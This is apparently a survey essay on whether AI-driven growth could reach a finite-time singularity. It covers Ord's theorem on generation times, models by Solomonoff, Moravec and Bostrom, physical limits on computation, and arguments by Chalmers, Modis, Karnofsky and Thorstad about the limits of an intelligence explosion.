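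Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. Over five rounds, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With the same starting value, the solution to the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at time 1. If each round takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at time 1 and never becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

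A singularity is possible only if the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His theorem states that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting value plus that total. Both conditions are therefore necessary. To see that they are also sufficient, suppose both hold and let S be the sum of the generation times. Because the gains add up to infinity, A passes any given finite level after finitely many rounds, and those rounds all end before S.

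Ord calls the requirement on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps. Generation times can approach zero and still fail the condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, fail because their sum grows without limit, though slowly. Rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year, and so on, satisfy it because their sum is finite.

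A process that easily meets one condition still has no singularity if it fails the other. In one of Ord's examples, which I'll call the fast process, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the slow process, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. A starts at 1 in both. After about two years, both have finished four rounds, and A is a 620-digit number in the fast process and about 3 in the slow one. Only the slow process has a singularity, which arrives after about a hundred years, but the fast process is the greater concern for the next decade.

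The generation time matters so much because a singularity requires the curve of A to become vertical. Larger gains per generation make the curve steeper, but never vertical if every generation takes the same time. The curve does become vertical if the generations shorten quickly enough, even if each one adds the same amount to A.

Doubling time, which people quote more often, combines the height (how much each round gains) and the width (how long it takes). If A starts at 2 and squares itself once a year, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, then two, four and eight times in the following years. The doubling time falls toward zero, but every round still takes a year and A never becomes infinite. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, also warns that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one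 shorter.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Feedback loops in AI research take decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for a better way of training models, and seconds for a better scaffold (the software around a model). The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably find some improvements and then run out of them.

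Even a short delay prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, provided the delay never shrinks. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) proved this in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* for a model in which AI systems from D months ago do today's research. Over any period of D months, the workforce depends only on systems that existed before the period began, so both the workforce and the growth are finite. The proof assumes that no other feedback acts instantly. With a three-month delay and the paper's illustrative exponents, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

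### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an early forecast that contains such an infinity in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Computing costs were halving about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial computer scientists could do as much as the human ones, costs would halve in two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still. His equations reach infinity roughly 5 to 21 years after this process begins, depending on how much money is spent on the machines. In his main example, the process begins around 2025 and takes about 11 years.

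Moravec arrived at a similar result from different assumptions. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed then follows the r = 2 equation. Adding people who work at a steady pace doesn't remove the singularity. He suspected the link from knowledge to speed was too optimistic and weakened it step by step, but the model still reached infinity in a finite time when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge.

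Ord gives a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Each doubling of computing speed makes the artificial researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 24 months, the others take 12, 6, 3 and so on, for a total of 48 months. Each doubling also adds more speed than the last, so both conditions of the theorem hold and speed reaches infinity at month 48.

Now add a floor: no doubling can take less than one month, perhaps because a chip factory needs that long to change over.

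| Doublings completed | Total increase | Month, without a floor | Month, with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64-fold | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 18 | 262,144-fold | 47.9998 | 59.5 |

The floor makes no difference until month 46.5. After that, speed doubles once a month, so growth is exponential and speed never becomes infinite. But by month 60 speed has still doubled 18 times, a 262,144-fold rise, compared with less than sixfold if it had kept doubling every 24 months. The impossibility of infinite speed therefore doesn't rule out an enormous rise within five years.

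Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through similar phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. Automation then shortens the rounds, which makes growth super-exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then levels off as capability approaches whatever ceiling there is.

### Choosing what to measure

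So far the scale for A has been unspecified, but the choice of scale can change the kind of growth. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Whether growth is super-exponential can depend on the scale in the same way, but whether it has a singularity depends less on the scale. If A passes every finite value before some date, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other, so researchers can look for a singularity without first choosing between a scale and its logarithm.

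Some reasonable measures are not similar, and the choice between them can create or remove a singularity. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. Imagine an AI system that gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. At first it fails once in every 10 tasks, after five months once in 20, and after nine months once in 100. At month 10 it gets everything right, and the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. That number follows the r = 2 equation exactly, while the percentage correct rises in a straight line from 90 to 100.

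Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the way they describe a thing and not from the thing itself. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a better choice of coordinates removes it. The singularity at the center remains in any coordinates. Kurzweil stressed in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that he took his metaphor from the event horizon, where the singularity is only a coordinate one.

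The best-known measure of AI progress has the same weakness. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. These time horizons have grown exponentially or faster. METR's current tasks take people at most 16 hours, and it warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. Ord's objection would apply even if METR had unlimited longer tasks. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the system never fails at tasks of this kind, most of which are routine computer work. It might still be poor at learning on the job or at having original ideas, and another system might solve far harder problems with less computing power.

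An actual infinity is therefore not always absurd, since a measure such as the time between failures could reach it without anything remarkable happening. But Ord doubts that such measures would drive an explosion, because they describe how long a system can keep going, and a singularity requires rounds of research to get faster. Computational efficiency could shorten the rounds, but it is limited too. Much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, so even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that excels where no such check exists.

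### How early an observer could tell

Moravec remarked that his curve could pass for an exponential until shortly before the end. Ord's theorem explains why this difficulty is general. Whether a sum or an integral is finite depends on what happens all the way to infinity, which no data can cover. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly like e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore evidence for a singularity only over the range that the data cover.

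Distinguishing accelerating growth from steady exponential growth is easier, and Li and colleagues calculated how early it can be done. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. Each one multiplies A by the same factor and makes the next one likely to come sooner. The average pace starts at the equivalent of one doubling every 4.5 months, and the exponent r is 1.39. Without randomness, A would reach infinity after 16.65 months. With randomness, if each improvement doubles A, the average is 19 months, and 90% of outcomes fall between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

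They then imagined an observer who sees every improvement arrive, and who knows the starting pace and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if growth is accelerating. After a number of improvements fixed in advance, the observer decides whether growth is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The table gives the smallest number of improvements that keeps the error within this limit. The times in the table are averages for the case where growth is accelerating.

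| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Rise in A by then | Time taken | Time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

Small improvements give an early warning because there are so many of them. Each doubling takes on average 76% as long as the last, but individual times vary so much that it takes nine doublings to be reasonably sure the times are shrinking. By then, more than nine-tenths of the expected time until growth reaches infinity has passed.

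Real observers would have a harder time in most respects. They see papers and product releases, and have to guess which of them made research faster. Not knowing the starting pace would probably raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. But a company or a regulator could examine things the imaginary observer can't, such as what is causing each improvement. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading labs to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

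In this model, forecasts don't become more precise relative to the time left as the date approaches, even for someone who knows all the parameters. When improvements are doublings, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90% of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times. If a safeguard takes a year to build and needs a 95% chance of being ready in time, work on it must start before the expected doubling time falls below 5.6 months. The example starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so even a safeguard started on the first day would have less than a 95% chance of being ready.

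When r is barely above 1, growth takes a long time to reach infinity, as with the 144 years for r = 1.01. If r is uncertain and values just above 1 are possible, the average waiting time is infinite, even if we know that the singularity will come. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate theorems and are not forecasts. No one has measured a quantity that corresponds directly to the size of a typical improvement, which matters most in the table.

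### What the infinity means

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects the infinity to happen. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists "infinite progress" as one of the term's nine meanings and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Solomonoff wrote that infinities like his in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and he instead predicted a hundredfold increase in the scientific community. The September 2026 working paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose equations Li and colleagues used, defines an explosion as years of advances in months or less, which doesn't require anything to be infinite.

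One could object that an equation with an impossible consequence must be wrong. Sandberg quotes two conditions that economists have placed on any plausible account of how knowledge grows: knowledge can't become infinite in a finite time, and it can't have started from nothing at a finite date in the past. If knowledge follows dA/dt = kA^r, every r above 1 breaks the first condition and every r below 1 breaks the second. Only exponential growth (r = 1) meets both, so the argument seems to rule out an explosion by logic alone.

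Sandberg replies that no one has to assume the equation holds for all time. This seems right, since the same objection would rule out exponential models too. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially for a while, and biologists don't reject the exponential because it would eventually require more bacteria than there are atoms. A hyperbola can likewise fit part of a process. The hyperbola that researchers fitted to world population in 1960 reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. That prediction was wrong, but the error alone doesn't tell us how well the curve described earlier centuries.

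The infinity in a model therefore means that something the model leaves out, perhaps a limit on intelligence or a minimum generation time, must take over before that date. The r = 2 curve must fail very close to its date, because it fits all growth beyond a thousandfold rise into the final 13 hours, and a single training run that takes a day would be enough to make it wrong. It could still be accurate up to that point.

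This also answers the literal part of the 2023 trilemma. A forecast based on a hyperbola is consistent if it covers only the period before the model fails, and it is testable if it names a quantity and a range. For example, the forecast "a thousandfold rise in 5.4 years, where an exponential would take ten" could be true even if growth stopped permanently a week later.

A speed-up can also be dangerous without reaching infinity, or even having a growth rate that keeps rising. Ord imagines AI that makes AI research ten times faster, with the speed-up never growing beyond tenfold. If progress was exponential before, it stays exponential at a higher rate, and the labs make a decade of human-paced progress every year.

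## Physical limits: whether progress could be unbounded

How long a tenfold speed-up could last depends on how much is left to improve. Critics often object that nothing can grow forever in a finite universe. That is a good objection to only one of three claims that people make about progress:

- It has no limit at all, so given enough time it passes every level.
- Its limits are far away, many factors of ten above the present.
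- It will be super-exponential for a while, wherever it ends.

Growth can be slow and still have no limit, as when a quantity rises by one unit a century forever. It can also accelerate until it reaches a limit, as when a fire spreads across a small island until it runs out of trees. The versions of the singularity depend on different claims about the speed and limits of progress.

| Version | No limit at all | Far-off limits | Super-exponential growth for a while |
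|---|---|---|---|
| Literal finite-time singularity | Needed | Follows from having no limit | Needed |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Not needed | Needed, at least for minds | Not needed, though Vinge expected it |
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Not needed | Needed | Not needed, though Kurzweil expects it |
| Transformative AGI | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

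Transformative AGI requires only that machines can match people at a competitive cost. The human brain is good evidence that physics permits this, because it runs on about 20 watts, or about $18 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The evidence is weaker for anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on living tissue. Fisher and Severini list whether it does among the main questions that divide people who expect a transformation from skeptics.

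### Heat, speed and space

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat when it erases a bit, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one, so the information in an erased bit must go either into another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

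Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that lose information. A NOT gate loses none, because its output reveals its input, but an AND gate loses some, because three of its four possible inputs give the output 0. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps, which lose no information, so computing as such has no minimum energy. But real computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which is subject to Landauer's minimum.

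Lloyd's own bound limits a computer's speed. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, so it can take at most 2E/πħ logical steps a second. By Einstein's formula, a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 steps a second. Dividing the computer into parallel parts doesn't raise the total, because the parts share the same energy. A one-kilogram computer that occupies one liter can hold about 10^31 bits.

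A computer at this bound would have turned all its mass into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made very few errors, removing them would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform roughly 10^40 steps a second. According to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, gravity lowers the ultimate bound by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing, which still leaves more than 10^41 steps a second.

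A civilization that wants more than a kilogram of matter can collect more, but it can't expand faster than light. Sandberg points out that the volume of space within reach after t years therefore grows at most as t³. The relative growth rate is then 3/t, so a civilization spreading at the speed of light in every direction would gain territory at 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a millennium. Exponential growth at any constant rate, however low, would eventually exceed this limit.

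On Earth, waste heat becomes a problem much earlier. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, now about 20 trillion watts, or 1/6,000 of the sunlight the planet absorbs. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, which is tenfold a century, this heat would equal the absorbed sunlight in about 380 years. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the heat raises that temperature by 19%. The average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to roughly 70°C if nothing else about the atmosphere changed. Solar panels on the ground largely avoid the problem because they use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but they can't collect more sunlight than arrives.

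### How much room is left above present computers

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient CMOS, the standard chip technology, can become. They added the energy needed to switch the transistors in one arithmetic operation to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. For each factor, such as voltage or wire length, they used a range from today's values down to what physics and engineering might allow. Their middle estimate of the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, but it could easily be off by a factor of five in either direction.

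The table compares this estimate with the more distant bounds. The last three rows are rough calculations that treat an H100 as a one-kilogram machine and one of its operations as about a thousand logical steps.

| Limit | What it assumes | Room above an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips | Digital silicon that loses the energy of every switch as heat | 200 times the work per joule |
| Landauer's minimum at room temperature | 500 bits erased per operation, with no energy spent on wires or reliability | 500,000 times the work per joule |
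| Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter | One bit per nucleus and almost no erasing | 10^22 times the speed |
| Lloyd's ultimate bound | All mass turned into energy and under perfect control | More than 10^32 times the speed |

The two largest numbers are poor guides to what anyone could build. If each of the 10^40 steps a second in ordinary matter erased one bit at room temperature, a kilogram would give off over 200 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Heat therefore limits a computer long before quantum mechanics does, unless its designers make almost every step reversible. Engineers have built reversible circuits, but Ho and colleagues leave them out of their estimate because using them would require substantially redesigning today's chips.

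Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would achieve the 200-fold improvement and reach the nearest limit in about 21 years, around 2044. At ten times that pace, they would take about two years. The limit also restricts how cheap computing can become at a given energy price. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the hardware became free and chips reached the estimated limit, computing would become about 2,300 times cheaper, and it could get no cheaper unless the price of energy fell.

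That would still leave plenty of room for AGI. If computers added heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the planet would warm by about 0.7°C, and conventional chips at their limit could do the work of some 350 trillion H100s. Kurzweil puts a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations a second. If one of his calculations is worth one operation on a chip, there would be room for 35 billion brains on his highest figure and 35 trillion on his lowest. The electricity for one brain would cost about $30 a year on the lowest figure, but $30,000 on the highest, as much as a modest American salary. Nobody knows how much computation human-level work requires, and an efficient program might need much less than a brain does.

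Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated how far an intelligence explosion could go before reaching physical limits. It measures this in effective compute, which treats halving the computing power a program needs as equivalent to doubling the number of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that better software could add about 13 factors of ten and better chip technology about 6. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that making more chips could add about 5 on Earth and another 9 with solar power in space. AI uses only 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, so its share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying these two increases gives the figure for Earth.

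Excluding the part in space, these estimates add up to 24 factors of ten, or about 80 doublings. At one doubling a month, growth would reach that limit in less than seven years. The software figure is the largest part of the total and the hardest to check, because no law of physics determines how efficient a program can be. A trillionfold increase in effective compute also wouldn't necessarily produce a trillionfold increase in anything people want.

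### Two percent a year for 8,200 years

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Growth of 2% a year sounds modest, and rich countries have become used to it. It doubles an economy every 35 years. Over 8,200 years it multiplies the economy by

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky divides a high estimate of our galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest atom, and gets 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, which he rounds up to 10^70. Even light could not leave the galaxy in 8,200 years, so by then each atom within reach would have to support at least three economies the size of today's. He also cites a similar calculation for energy. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the entire output of the Sun within 1,400 years and of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

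Eight thousand years is less time than people have been farming. Karnofsky concludes that the growth we think of as normal must be temporary and will end in stagnation, collapse, or an explosion that uses up the remaining room for growth sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20. This is a strong argument against endless growth in material output, but it gives no reason to expect stagnation rather than an explosion.

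### Ceilings below the laws of physics

Progress in AI could stop long before it reaches any of these bounds. Ord lists the ceilings that an intelligence explosion might hit, starting with the highest:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn facts, can lose a game that starts from a hopeless position, and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** The best possible mind in our solar system has the energy of one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others is slow.
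- **The kind of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The kind of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of its computing power than some other design would.
- **Training data.** A lot of skill is hard to put into words, so a very intelligent system may lack the examples to learn it from.
- **The starting point.** The first self-improving system may have weaknesses that stop its progress early.

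People who expect an explosion to end in near-omniscience assume that only the first ceiling matters. If a lower ceiling stops an explosion, then explosions that begin with different systems could end at quite different levels. A ceiling on one kind of hardware or algorithm may also be temporary, since a better kind could replace that one, but developing it might take years.

The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that a ceiling is both certain and near. His starting point is the logistic law, on which growth is proportional to how far a process has come and also to how far it has left to go:

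dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

M is the ceiling on X. While X is small compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. By the time X reaches 13% of M, the matching exponential is 15% too high, and Modis thinks most people would agree that the two curves differ visibly. A process that still looks exponential has therefore reached at most about 13% of its ceiling and has at least a sevenfold rise ahead. He also argues that nothing can have a serious impact on society before it reaches roughly a tenth of its final size. American oil production, for example, was at about 7% of its ceiling when cars had replaced horses. He concludes that the trends in Kurzweil's book, which already have a serious impact, will grow only by another factor of 7 to 14.

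The logistic law describes many things well, and Modis has used it successfully. He used data up to 1988 to predict that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths in the 1990s. Others feared much worse, but he was roughly right. But his rule about serious impact fails for computing, the case that matters most here. Computers had already transformed offices and banks by 2000, when an Intel Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, about 1,900 times as many.

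Modis's own forecasts for computing were also too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before leveling off in the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors that year and about eleven times as many by 2022. He was right that growth would slow, since doubling every two years would have produced a 32-fold rise over the decade. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% within ten years, before a later wave of growth. By 2022 about two thirds of the world's people were online.

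Kurzweil expects new technologies to take over from those that level off, but Modis replies that such a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In a finite world he must be right eventually, but his argument doesn't establish how high the larger curve goes. His fits to world population show how hard it is to estimate a curve's ceiling from early data. The curve fitted to twentieth-century data levels off below 10 billion people, while the curve fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, give or take 75%.

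In a later update, Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* counts historical milestones instead. An exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis sees none. His logistic trend puts the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biotechnology. But what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgment, and a historian of AI might well include the spread of deep learning in the 2010s.

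### Whether knowledge has a limit

Kurzweil agrees with Modis that growth must end but disagrees about when. *singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes that the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* derives equations with a finite-time singularity, which Kurzweil dismisses, as he did in 2003, on the grounds that the world is finite. In the book's epilogue, he estimates that the whole universe could support about 10^90 calculations a second. He speculates only at the end that a future civilization might create or colonize other universes and so exceed any finite level.

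Even distant physical limits can constrain his forecasts. He expects civilization to reach 10^60 calculations a second by 2099. If each calculation erased one bit at room temperature, this would require the power output of more than seven trillion suns. The forecast therefore depends on computers that erase almost no bits, and a steady curve of past progress is no evidence that people can build them.

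One proposal, by the physicist Frank Tipler, does require infinite progress. He proposed that if the universe collapses in the right way, its inhabitants could process an infinite amount of information before the end. Sandberg explains that they would never experience an end, because they would have infinitely many thoughts in the time remaining. But astronomers have since found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes a collapse look unlikely.

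The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that someone with the right knowledge can bring about any physical change the laws of nature don't forbid. If something always prevented such a change, that regularity would itself be a law of nature. He also argues that knowledge is never complete, because our explanations always contain errors and each solution reveals new problems. He thinks people can already understand anything that is understandable, so machines might be faster or have better memories but would not be a higher kind of mind.

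Memory is the main difficulty for this argument. A liter of matter holds some 10^31 bits at most, so it can store only finitely many theories. A better theory may take up less space than what it replaces, as Newton's laws did when they replaced volumes of tables about the planets, but among finitely many theories one must be the best. Knowledge can therefore grow without limit only if its owners keep acquiring memory and energy. Deutsch suggests that they might one day harness the dark energy that drives the expansion of the universe. They would have to collect it over ever greater distances, so their computers would run ever more slowly. Knowledge would then grow without limit but at a slowing rate, which is nearly the opposite of a singularity.

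### Whether usefulness could outgrow matter

Some of Karnofsky's readers objected that an economy can become more valuable without using more atoms. A novel, for example, can be worth more than a phone book of the same weight. Sandberg likewise thinks an upper limit is less obvious for culture or "pure value" than for physical growth.

Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, grants that this is possible in theory and asks what it would involve. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that for every atom in the galaxy there is a person who has a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach this level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is slightly higher because he puts ten times too many seconds in a year, an error that adds only 116 years at 2% growth.) Another 1,200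 years of growth would require each person's year to become 20 billion times better.

Many kinds of usefulness have a ceiling that doesn't depend on how much matter is available. Vaccines reduced the number of smallpox cases to zero, and no later technology can improve on that. Other kinds may have no known ceiling, but a mind made of finite matter has only finitely many states, so on any fixed scale of value one of them is the best. Growth could continue past that point only if the scale changed. For example, each generation might forever judge itself 2% better off than the last by its own tastes, even if those tastes changed in a repeating cycle.

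## Arguments and models: whether AI that improves AI would run far past human level

The laws of physics allow machines far more capable than today's, and probably far more capable than the human brain. Whether AI would reach that level by improving itself is a separate question, and it matters for the versions of the singularity that need superintelligence. In 1965, Good treated it as obvious that AI would. Philosophers have since broken his reasoning into premises, and economists have found ways to quantify the weakest one.

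### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
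2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. If machines turned out to be unable to design better machines, that would not count as a defeater, and the argument would be wrong.

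Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. Some philosophers object that such a system might lack consciousness or real understanding. Chalmers replied that only behavior matters here, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. That estimate now looks cautious, and the first premise has become much easier to accept.

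The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't have cleverer children by trying harder. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the second premise fails only if people can't build anything cleverer than themselves, and it would be an odd coincidence if the limit were exactly at human level.

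The third premise draws on Good's reasoning. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, on some reasonable scale. Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If so, the first AI+ can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and that successor can do the same in turn. At 10% a generation, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. For this to happen, the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine through those 49 generations.

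The calculation leaves out time. If each generation took a year, the hundredfold rise would take half a century. Chalmers got "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

He also gave an example of how the thesis could fail: a 10% gain might yield only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above that of the original designers. If the gains shrank more slowly, to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2% and so on, there would be no ceiling, but a hundredfold rise would take about 6 × 10^19 generations. The third premise therefore requires gains to stay close to proportional for dozens of generations.

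Chalmers allowed for three kinds of obstacle:

- Structural obstacles stop the sequence itself. Human intelligence might be near the maximum, people might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or returns might diminish.
- Correlation obstacles arise if the skill that grows, such as programming, doesn't bring other skills with it. Chalmers thought a good enough designer might still be able to build separate systems that have those skills.
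- Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters. Chalmers thought the likeliest were motivational: people might decide to stop, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor was against its own interests.

He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but answered it in only a few sentences. He wrote that a 10% gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. As evidence, he argued that Alan Turing's design ability was relatively close to an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing of importance.

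### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Thorstad summarizes before criticizing it. Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If the system does its own design work and its contribution is proportional to its intelligence I, its intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant. Bostrom got faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I.

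He based this on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose a roughly constant effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit must be falling as 1/I. Now let the system contribute to its own design. If I is 1 when its contribution equals that of its human developers, and the developers carry on as before, then

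dI/dt = k(1 + I) × I

where k is the old growth rate. The first factor is the combined effort of people and machine, and the second comes from dividing by 1/I. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold rise in about 18 months and reaches infinity almost immediately afterwards.

Bostrom also gave specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers could quickly simplify the first brain emulation, train a system on far more text, or run it on better hardware. A single clever insight might be enough, or a system might start to improve quickly once its general reasoning was good enough to work on itself. Thorstad finds the first three plausible but thinks they would produce much less than an intelligence explosion. For example, he points out that humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, which have helped us only to a limited extent. He thinks the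 last two just restate what Bostrom needed to prove.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. His five reasons concern Chalmers's third premise and mostly do not address the first two.

| Reason for doubt | Example or evidence | What it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence | The hypothesis needs very fast growth until machines exceed people as people exceed mice | Confidence in the third premise as a whole |
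| Good ideas get harder to find | Approved drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to under one in the 2000s | The proportionality thesis and Bostrom's falling recalcitrance |
| Bottlenecks | If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster | "Soon after" in the third premise |
| Physical constraints | The best transistors are about ten atoms across, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars | The number of generations before growth stops |
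| Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs | Exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting | The step from better hardware to more intelligence |

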